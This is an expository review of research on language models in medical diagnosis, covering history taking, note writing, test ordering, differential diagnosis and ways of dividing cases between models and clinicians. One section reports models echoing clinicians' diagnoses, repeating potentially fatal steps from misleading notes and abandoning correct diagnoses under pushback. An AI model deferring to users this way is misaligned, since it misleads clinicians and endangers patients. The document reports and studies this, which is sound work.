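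Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The rest of the loss occurred after the models answered. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

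In this trial the users decided what to tell the model, whereas a doctor taking a history decides what to ask. Google built a system called AMIE that also chooses its own questions. The tables accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, include a blinded comparison of AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. AMIE and the doctors interviewed patient actors by text across 159 scenarios. AMIE ranked the correct condition first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. The format probably favoured AMIE, since the doctors were not used to text consultations and an actor with a script can answer a good question clearly.

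### Summarising the record

Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's consultation notes, also found that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts are much longer than notes, so counts per note are easier to compare. Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. The 450 notes had 286 major omissions, or nearly two for every three notes, and 84 major hallucinations, or about one for every five notes.

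The model's error rate depended heavily on its instructions. With one set, 25 notes contained 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A revised set reduced these to 1 and 10. But when the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing, the totals rose to 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A hospital using the same model with its own instructions therefore can't assume that its error rate will be near 1.47%.

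Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians' notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. GPT-4's notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, although the research behind those estimates may have counted errors and omissions differently. GPT-4 was also summarizing single primary care consultations, which are much shorter than a hospital record built up over years.

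*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures for a related task, listing the medicines each patient took at home. The agent tested, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record system and questions a simulated patient. MIRA recorded 95.2% of the medicines in the hospital's own list, and 99.6% of its entries were correct. Again, omissions were much more common than inventions.

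### Examining the patient and choosing tests

None of these systems physically examined a patient. MIRA requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for board-certified physicians using the same software. The software responded with what a clinician had written down at the time, so these percentages show only how often an examination was requested. A later version of AMIE could read skin photographs, heart tracings and documents during a consultation, though a person still had to take the photographs and record the tracings. The correct condition was among its top three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for 19 primary care doctors.

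Models do well at choosing a single test from a complete case. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview published case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine and asked which tests it would order next. Two physicians judged the choice correct in 87.5% of cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. No doctors attempted the same task for comparison.

A real work-up is a series of choices, each depending on the last result. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in Science in October 2026, has a language model work this way. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks a question or orders a test, and a separate program that holds the full case releases only the information requested. The language model plays several doctors who propose competing diagnoses and debate whether the next test is worth its price. After each result, the system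 revises its list of diagnoses and either continues or commits to one.

On 304 difficult cases from the same journal, MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in about 83%, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*. General physicians were correct in 36% with textbooks and online resources, and in about 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system was correct in 80% and physicians in 47%. The system's advantage depends heavily on whether physicians can look things up, as they do at work. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* reported an earlier version of the research, in which 21 doctors without outside resources averaged 20% and the system appeared four times as accurate. When doctors could use those resources, the ratio fell to a little over two.

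Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes some weaknesses in the emergency cases. Clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnosis in 71 of them and corrected 13. If the other cases have a similar share of mistakes, the recorded diagnoses are wrong often enough to distort both scores. When a record lacked a requested finding, the program could make one up, so the system and the doctors may sometimes have reasoned from invented results. Microsoft reports that the system's work-ups cost less than the doctors', but it calculated the costs from standard US prices and has not measured savings in a hospital.

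MIRA chose among individual blood tests and scans, and Ferber and colleagues compared its orders with those in the original hospital records. It requested 51.1% of the blood measurements that the hospital had made, while board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. For imaging, the physicians were closer to the hospital's choices, scoring 61.5% to MIRA's 55.3%. A higher score means closer agreement with one American hospital, which made about 36 blood measurements per patient. A doctor who ordered fewer may have missed something or correctly judged the rest unnecessary.

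### Interpreting results

Interpreting test results is among the least studied subtasks, and models do less well on it. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases, which 553 practitioners had already answered. It performed about as well as the older GPT-4, and its estimates were clearly closer to the reference values only for the heart stress test, although it did far better than GPT-4 on other tasks in the same study.

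The SCT-Bench benchmark tests something similar with 750 questions about how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a system can get near-perfect scores on multiple-choice medical exams and still do poorly on SCT-Bench. Interpreting the negative blood test in the invented case of the 58-year-old with chest pain required the skill this benchmark tests. Naming pulmonary embolism as a possibility appears to be a separate ability from judging how much a negative result should reassure the clinician, and models have improved more at the first.

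### Listing and ranking possible diagnoses

Models look best at listing possible diagnoses. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and ranked it first in 52%. Some of the cases could have been in its training data, so Brodeur and colleagues compared those published before and after its training ended. The model scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones. The difference could easily be chance, but judging from these percentages, only about 34 cases were newer, too few to rule out some memorisation.

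The more informative experiment used real emergency patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each read the patient's record from three points in the visit and listed possible diagnoses at each point. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell. The figures below, from the 2024 preprint, are the shares of 79 cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

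| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version published in Science in 2026 covers 76 patients. According to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 scored 67.1% at triage, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. In the preprint, it was ahead of the better physician by nine patients at triage and three at admission. Two physicians are a small sample, and neither was treating the patients.

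A model with a high average score can still leave the most dangerous possibilities off its list of diagnoses. In a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the conditions that a doctor must not miss appeared in o1-preview's first list. The median was 92%, not significantly better than the physicians' results.

MIRA had to collect its own information before ranking possible diagnoses. Ferber and colleagues compared it with two groups of doctors on 311 emergency cases, all using the same simulated record system. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and board-certified physicians. It was weaker on common infections. In the full set of 574 cases, it identified 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Every patient had one of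 eight conditions, so the study cannot show how often MIRA would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a harmless stomach ache.

### Deciding when to stop, and explaining the conclusion

MAI-DxO has to decide when to stop investigating, but its accuracy and total cost don't show whether it stopped too soon in a particular case. The nearest separate measurement comes from an experiment in which a modified MIRA decided whether to admit each of 80 patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed, but also 6 of the 20 embolism patients and 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs a bed, although it uses beds that other patients may need.

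Models write up their reasoning very well. When physicians graded written reasoning at four stages of 20 teaching cases, o1-preview received full marks for 78 of 80 write-ups and attending physicians for 28 of 80. A clear argument earns marks, and a language model can produce one even when its conclusion is wrong. Explaining the conclusion to a patient is harder. In the Oxford trial, many people left a relevant condition out of their answer even though it was on their screen.

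### Why prepared cases overstate performance

People who write cases for medical journals know the diagnosis, so they include the clues readers need and leave out most irrelevant details. A case about the 58-year-old with chest pain would mention the long flight because it points to pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis. A model that solves such a case has shown that it can combine the relevant facts after someone else has found them.

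In the Oxford study, the models' success fell from 94.9% with the full scenario to about 69% when an untrained person supplied the facts, and the person's final answer was right about half as often as the model's. Exam scores did not predict this drop. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

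Many researchers try to solve this problem with simulated patients, usually a second language model that answers questions from a file. When Bean and colleagues tried this, their simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and struggled with different scenarios. MIRA was also tested on a simulated patient, so its results may not reflect how it would do with real ones. Ferber and colleagues showed that their simulated patient gave consistent answers 99.4% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis early. This makes the comparison with doctors fair, since everyone questioned the same patient, but real patients in emergency departments are less consistent. They forget things, contradict themselves and answer a different question from the one asked.

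MIRA's accuracy may also depend on the patient's sex. When the researchers changed the patient's sex, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points across 80 cases. They concluded that performance was stable because the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with so few cases the question is better treated as open.

The emergency study of o1 is the best evidence that the models' results don't depend entirely on tidy cases. The records were unedited, and o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. But a nurse or doctor had already spoken to the patient and written the notes. The model also worked only from text, as Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the study, pointed out in NDTV's *AI Diagnoses Rare Diseases Better Than Doctors, Major Study Finds*. Clinicians also listen to patients and look at images. The emergency cases in the o1, MIRA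 and MAI-DxO projects all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. MIRA and MAI-DxO both used MIMIC-IV, a research database of its records. Microsoft plans its next study there too, with patients who talk to the system directly.

### Which models the studies tested

Publication takes so long that most of these results describe models that developers have since replaced.

| Study | Models | Released |
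|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| AMIE, text interviews | PaLM 2, adapted | May 2023 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | April to May 2024 |
| Ferber and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1-preview | May and September 2024 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview, o1 | September and December 2024 |
| AMIE, with images | Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 |
| MAI-DxO, 2025 version | o3 and others | April 2025 for o3 |

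Current models would probably rank diagnoses better than these models did. On the same 70 cases, GPT-4 found the correct diagnosis or a close one in 72.9%, and o1-preview, released only 18 months later, did so in 88.6%. It is harder to judge whether history taking has improved as much. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A better model still cannot use a symptom that nobody mentions, though it might be better at asking about it.

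### Accuracy and responsibility

These results have started an argument about which tasks should stay with doctors. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist, published an essay in JAMA with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In the extract in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they write that generative AI "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five cognitive tasks: eliciting medical information, establishing a differential diagnosis, specifying tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also predict that AI alone will beat doctors who work with AI, because human corrections will tend to make its results worse. Vinod Khosla, an investor, and Neal Khosla, who runs an online clinic called Curai Health that treats patients with AI, have a commercial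 interest in the answer.

The first three tasks are diagnostic, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is good for differential diagnosis when the facts are already in writing. For choosing tests, it is promising but comes from simulations. The claim about eliciting information rests largely on studies with actors and simulated patients, and the Oxford trial, which used real members of the public, is evidence against it. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, similarly objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them supported the thesis. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the essay was about the next four years. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but the essay also makes a claim about the present.

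Whyte also makes an argument that does not depend on the quality of the studies. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes the AMA's August 2026 framework, which accepts that individual tasks will change but holds that a physician's responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology, will not. Whyte asked whether patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would say no, perhaps because the model might be wrong or because they want somebody to answer for the decision. Better models would address only the first concern.

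According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept in an Annals of Internal Medicine commentary that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. Rodman is a senior author of the o1 study, so he is unlikely to underrate the models. But they see the clinician's lasting role as accountability, which means that someone owns the risk of acting under uncertainty and answers for what follows. They argue that the choice of what to do next often has no correct answer, because patients differ in which risks they will accept.

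In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he cannot bear to leave the cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which is more likely to kill him, and his doctor recommends monitoring. Diagnosis involves similar choices. A frail patient and a fit one with the same 2% chance of a serious disease might reasonably make different decisions about an invasive test, and no accuracy score would show that either was wrong.

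Some evidence suggests that models can reason about patient management. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five management cases, scored with marking schemes that an expert panel had developed. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. This makes it hard to argue that clinical judgment should be reserved for doctors because models are bad at it. The result is weaker evidence against Parsons and Rodman's argument, which concerns patients for whom the agreed answer is wrong, because the marking schemes gave credit for answers that experts had agreed on in advance.

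Their one claim about performance is that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". Researchers could test whether those decisions are also better. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that accuracy would not settle who is responsible. According to epocrates, they acknowledge that regulation and liability are still designed around a supervising human and that insurers have no category for care without a clinician.

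Parsons and Rodman also write that a clinician really owns a decision only when they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome. This condition would rule out much of what hospitals might call supervision. For example, a doctor who glances at a model's one-page summary and signs it has a stake in the outcome but hasn't reasoned about the decision.

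## Ways of dividing one case between model and clinician

Parsons and Rodman hold that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it, and whether they do depends partly on when they see the model's output. The order of work also determines which facts the clinician and the model each have, and whose words end up in the record. A hospital can divide a case in at least six ways. In all six, a clinician signs at the end, but what they sign ranges from their own reasoning to a finished draft from the model.

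| Arrangement | How the case proceeds | Who commits to a diagnosis first | What the clinician signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The clinician handles the case and asks the model questions at will | No fixed order | Their own diagnosis |
| Model first | The model analyses the case, and the clinician reads its answer before writing one | The model | Their own diagnosis, written after the model's |
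| Clinician first | The clinician writes an answer, and the model then responds | The clinician | The same answer, revised or confirmed |
| Live prompts | The clinician interviews the patient while the model listens and makes suggestions | Neither, since both form a view during the conversation | Their own diagnosis |
| Intake with later sign-off | The model interviews the patient and drafts a note | The model | The model's draft, edited or not |
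| Model leads | The model asks for findings and tests, and the clinician supplies them | The model | Agreement to act on the model's conclusion |

### Advice on request

In the simplest arrangement, clinicians have a chatbot and decide when to use it and what to type. The model has only the facts they enter.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement in late 2023 with 50 US physicians. All of them could use ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored all the answers.

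Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the clinicians working without it. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 30) because it comes from only three runs through the cases.

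The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that could apparently have raised their scores. Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors' prompts were the reason. The researchers had refined their own prompts over several rounds, while the doctors typed whatever they thought of. The doctors may also have received good advice and rejected it, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

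### Model first or clinician first

Several of the same researchers then tried a stricter procedure in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same six cases to 70 US clinicians, used the same marking scheme, and wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 that fixed the order of work.

In the model-first group, clinicians started by pasting the whole case into the system. The model listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, which the clinicians read before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, clinicians answered alone with ordinary references, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The model gave its analysis, followed by a table of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis. The clinicians then had to revise or confirm their answers.

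| Who produced the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Clinician first, after the model's response | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with either order than with ordinary references, but no higher than the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, which was missing in the earlier trial. However, their procedure also required clinicians to paste in the full case, so the model always had every fact, and more of these clinicians had used generative AI before than in the earlier trial. Either difference could explain some of the improvement. The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's first answers. People may improve their answers just by returning to a case, and no group in the trial reconsidered its answers without the model.

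The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher. It also spent less time on each case (631 seconds versus 688), but that difference could also be due to chance.

These results seem to favour putting the model first, but they are a weak test of the main risk of doing so, which is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happens when the model goes first, and they cite earlier research that found it in radiology. A clinician who anchors on the model's answer will still score well on cases that the model handles well. Anchoring does harm when the model is wrong, and there was little opportunity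 to observe that harm in a set of six cases on which the model averages 87%.

Having the clinician answer first at least leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the model's response. After clinicians saw it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Changes like these can't be counted in the model-first group, because those clinicians recorded no answer before seeing the model's. A hospital that used the model-first order would likewise be unable to tell how often its model misleads clinicians.

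### When the model echoes the clinician

Putting the clinician first has a different weakness, because the model's second opinion can partly repeat the clinician's. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but that answer was already in its input. In a sample of 58 encounters, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's proposed diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

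In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a clinician's notes affect a model's accuracy. They tested eight models on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Some models were tested at several settings for how much they reason before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version first analysed a case alone. It then received the case with notes from an expert, whose list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, or from a clinician who had missed it. With both kinds of notes, the researchers told it to do its own analysis.

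The expert's notes raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because a model could copy the diagnosis from the notes. The misleading notes lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. Clinicians had rated some of the next steps in the misleading notes as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

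When a model echoes the clinician's diagnosis, agreement between them is less informative. In an invented example, a clinician is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. An independent model proposes the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the clinician is right and 5% of those where the clinician is wrong. For a model that echoes the clinician, the figures are 95% and 40%.

| | Independent model | Echoing model |
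|---|---|---|
| Both agree and are right | 560 | 665 |
| Both agree and are wrong | 15 | 120 |
| Chance that a shared diagnosis is right | 97% | 85% |
| Clinician is wrong and the model disagrees | 285 | 180 |

When the clinician and the echoing model agree on a diagnosis, it is wrong about one time in seven instead of one in forty. Echoing also removes more than a third of the disagreements that could have alerted a mistaken clinician. Yet the echoing model probably seems more reliable to its users, because it agrees with them more often. In the invented case of the 58-year-old with chest pain, a clinician who types "probably a heart attack" may get back a list with heart attack at the top and take it as confirmation.

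Lopez and colleagues tested some remedies. When they added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, three newer models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. A clinician who is confidently wrong would not think to add such a sentence, so the software would have to add it every time. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, but the filter also removed about a fifth of an expert's useful suggestions.

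For models that easily conform to the clinician's answer, Everett and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer first, but the clinician may then anchor on it. Software could avoid both problems by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it only after the clinician has written one. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to ignore the clinician's answer, but withholding that answer is more dependable. Writing a full independent answer would still take the clinician as long as it would without a model.

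Even when the clinician and the model first answer separately, discussing the case afterwards can undo that separation. In an experiment by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians argued with the models after the first answer. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis in 97% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, and accepted a correct argument every time. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on kept its correct diagnosis in more than 90% of cases, but when it was wrong it accepted the clinician's correction only about 27% of the time. A clinician therefore cannot infer much from either model's reply to an objection, because GPT-4o accepts nearly all objections and GPT-5 rejects most of them. The arguments were scripted, so the experiment does not show how often real clinicians would press a wrong view.

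### Prompts during the consultation

Unlike the arrangements so far, a live assistant works while the clinician is still collecting the facts. During the interview, software transcribes the conversation and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The clinician can ignore all of it and writes the diagnosis at the end. The clinician's questions affect the model's list, and the list affects the next question, so neither the clinician's view nor the model's list is independent of the other. The advantage is that the assistant can suggest questions while the patient is still there to answer them. A prompt about recent travel would help the 58-year-old's clinician much more during the interview than after the patient had gone home.

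In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such an assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Doctors ranked it first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds (11%) longer.

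The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so the study compared some help with none. Goh and colleagues set a harder test by giving their control group ordinary references.

The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases. Accuracy with the assistant was 44 points higher in the most difficult quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. Some contrast is plausible, since a doctor who already knows the answer may gain nothing from more suggestions, but the true contrast is probably smaller than the measured one. The researchers defined a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got it wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If all three doctors missed a diagnosis through bad luck, the case counts as hard, and the assisted doctors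 would look better on it even if the assistant did nothing. The same process makes the assistant look worse than it is on easy cases.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of them, and in 19 of these (40%) the doctor made the same mistake without having seen it. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both doctors and models, so the 29 matching errors in the assisted consultations are not all evidence of automation bias.

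### Intake by the model, with sign-off later

Under any of the first four arrangements, a clinician spends about as long on the case as before, or longer. Handing the interview to the model could save much more time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE, the system that interviewed patient actors by text, designed for this purpose. It is called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, because it may not give patients any personal medical advice.

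g-AMIE begins with a general history. When it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions meant to distinguish between them. It then shows the patient a summary to correct, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. A second program screens each reply before the patient receives it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. Afterwards the system drafts a note, with an assessment and a plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor opens these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this hours after the interview.

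Showing the summary to the patient is a way to check it that takes little effort. The 58-year-old could object to "no recent travel" before any doctor relied on it. This check doesn't catch mistakes the system makes later, when it writes the note. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

For comparison, a group of 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same restricted job. Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE and once with each group. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing their source, and independent doctors rated the outcome.

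| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

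g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, but the job had been designed for a model. Doctors learn to reason towards a diagnosis and discuss it as they talk, and these had no training in holding back. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians. It also had no group of doctors who saw patients in the normal way, so it cannot show that intake with later sign-off is better or worse than an ordinary consultation.

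Doctors spent about 60% as long reviewing g-AMIE's work as other doctors had spent on entire text consultations in an earlier AMIE study. If the two studies are comparable, review saves a doctor roughly 40% of the time a consultation would take. g-AMIE's notes were long, and in interviews the reviewing doctors described reading and editing them as hard work.

The reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit, but their changes did not clearly help. According to the independent raters, editing improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. This is limited support for the prediction by Emanuel and his co-authors that human corrections would make an AI's results worse. The raters and reviewers may have disagreed, and many edits added a missing test or a more urgent referral instead of changing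 the diagnosis. The reviewers also could not question the patient themselves, which several wanted to do.

The arrangement gave the doctors little help in forming their own view, because the model's assessment was on the screen from the start. Sign-off is therefore a form of the model-first order in which the clinician never has to write an answer. A hospital could instead show the transcript first and reveal the assessment only after the doctor had entered a provisional diagnosis, but the review would then take even longer.

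### AMIE and PreA with real patients

AMIE has since interviewed real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a test, without a comparison group, of whether this could be done safely. Patients who had booked an appointment for a new, non-emergency problem chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, and 98 completed both the chat and the visit. The results appeared in The Lancet in October 2026.

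This version of AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to patients while a doctor watched every conversation live and could interrupt. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety, but they flagged one hallucination and added a clinical clarification in five cases. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician thought a mention of lymphoma might have made a patient anxious. g-AMIE is not allowed to give personal advice, partly so that patients don't hear about possibilities like that before a clinician has reviewed them.

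AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, with it in the top three in 75% and ranked first in 56%. These figures are useful because they come from patients rather than scripted actors, but the practice had already screened out emergencies, and AMIE could not read the medical record or examine anyone. Reviewers rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but preferred the doctors' plans on practicality and cost.

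Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that doctors read AMIE's transcript before 44 of the visits, said it helped them prepare for 33, and said it could have changed their approach in 25. Doctors returned the questionnaire for only 60 of the 98 visits, so the interview's usefulness in the other 38 is unknown. If the doctor doesn't read the transcript, the interview saves no time and may even add work, since a second doctor was supervising.

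Live supervision is hard to extend to many patients for the same reason. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, for which a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Later sign-off was meant to remove that burden. According to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, a randomized study is under way across the United States with the healthcare provider Included Health. The study may help show how much supervision AMIE needs in practice.

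The largest trial of intake by a model took place in two busy hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without a referral. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist as usual or to use a chatbot called PreA first, alone or with help from staff. PreA questioned the patient for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone before seeing the patient in person.

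Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading PreA's report, compared with about 4 seconds on a control report that gave only age and sex. Including reading time, specialists spent an average of roughly 65 seconds less per patient. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The specialists rated PreA's reports far above the control reports, which is to be expected because the control reports contained so little information.

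The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, so it does not show whether the diagnoses were more accurate. Tao and colleagues did check whether specialists were copying PreA. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of PreA's patients from those of other patients. It did little better than guessing, which they take as strong evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. A weaker conclusion is safer, since the notes could be similar either because doctors ignored PreA or because it suggested what they would have concluded anyway. Many notes also left out the diagnosis or the tests. When both PreA's report and the specialist's note gave a diagnosis, the two rarely disagreed.

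Fifteen seconds is enough to read a short report but not to verify it. Unlike g-AMIE's reviewers, PreA's specialists then met the patient and could notice if something in the report did not fit. But PreA also shortened the consultation that provided this check, and the trial did not measure whether the lost minute was repetition or a chance to catch mistakes.

### A model that leads

The last arrangement in the table reverses the usual roles. The model selects which finding to request next, and the clinician examines the patient or orders the test and reports the result. The model then revises its list of possible diagnoses and makes further requests until it proposes a conclusion for the clinician to accept or reject. MIRA and MAI-DxO, the two systems that requested their own tests in simulated cases, already work this way, except that software rather than a clinician returned the findings.

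Such a model can work without examining the patient itself, but it has to request the right information. A clinician who only answers requests might not report the 58-year-old's swollen calf if no request covers the legs. Software can reduce this risk by prompting the clinician at each step to add anything unexpected. The model also has to account for how reliable a reported finding is, since "the chest sounds clear" is stronger evidence from an experienced doctor than from a student in a noisy room.

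Google DeepMind has tested a related idea, in which the patient supplies the findings by video. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a system that talks with patients while a doctor keeps authority over their care. In 120 simulated visits, with doctors playing the patients, it corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided people through shoulder movements that revealed a torn tendon. Experienced doctors still did better overall, particularly at recognising warning signs and conducting the physical examination, skills the model needs when it leads.

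### Separate roles instead of shared ones

Advice on request and the two fixed orders give the model and the clinician the same task, in the hope that together they will do better than either would alone. In *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 article in the journal Radiology, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for separating their roles. In one version, the model prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant history, and the radiologist interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets the images first and the model then drafts the report. A third version assigns each case entirely to either the model or the radiologist.

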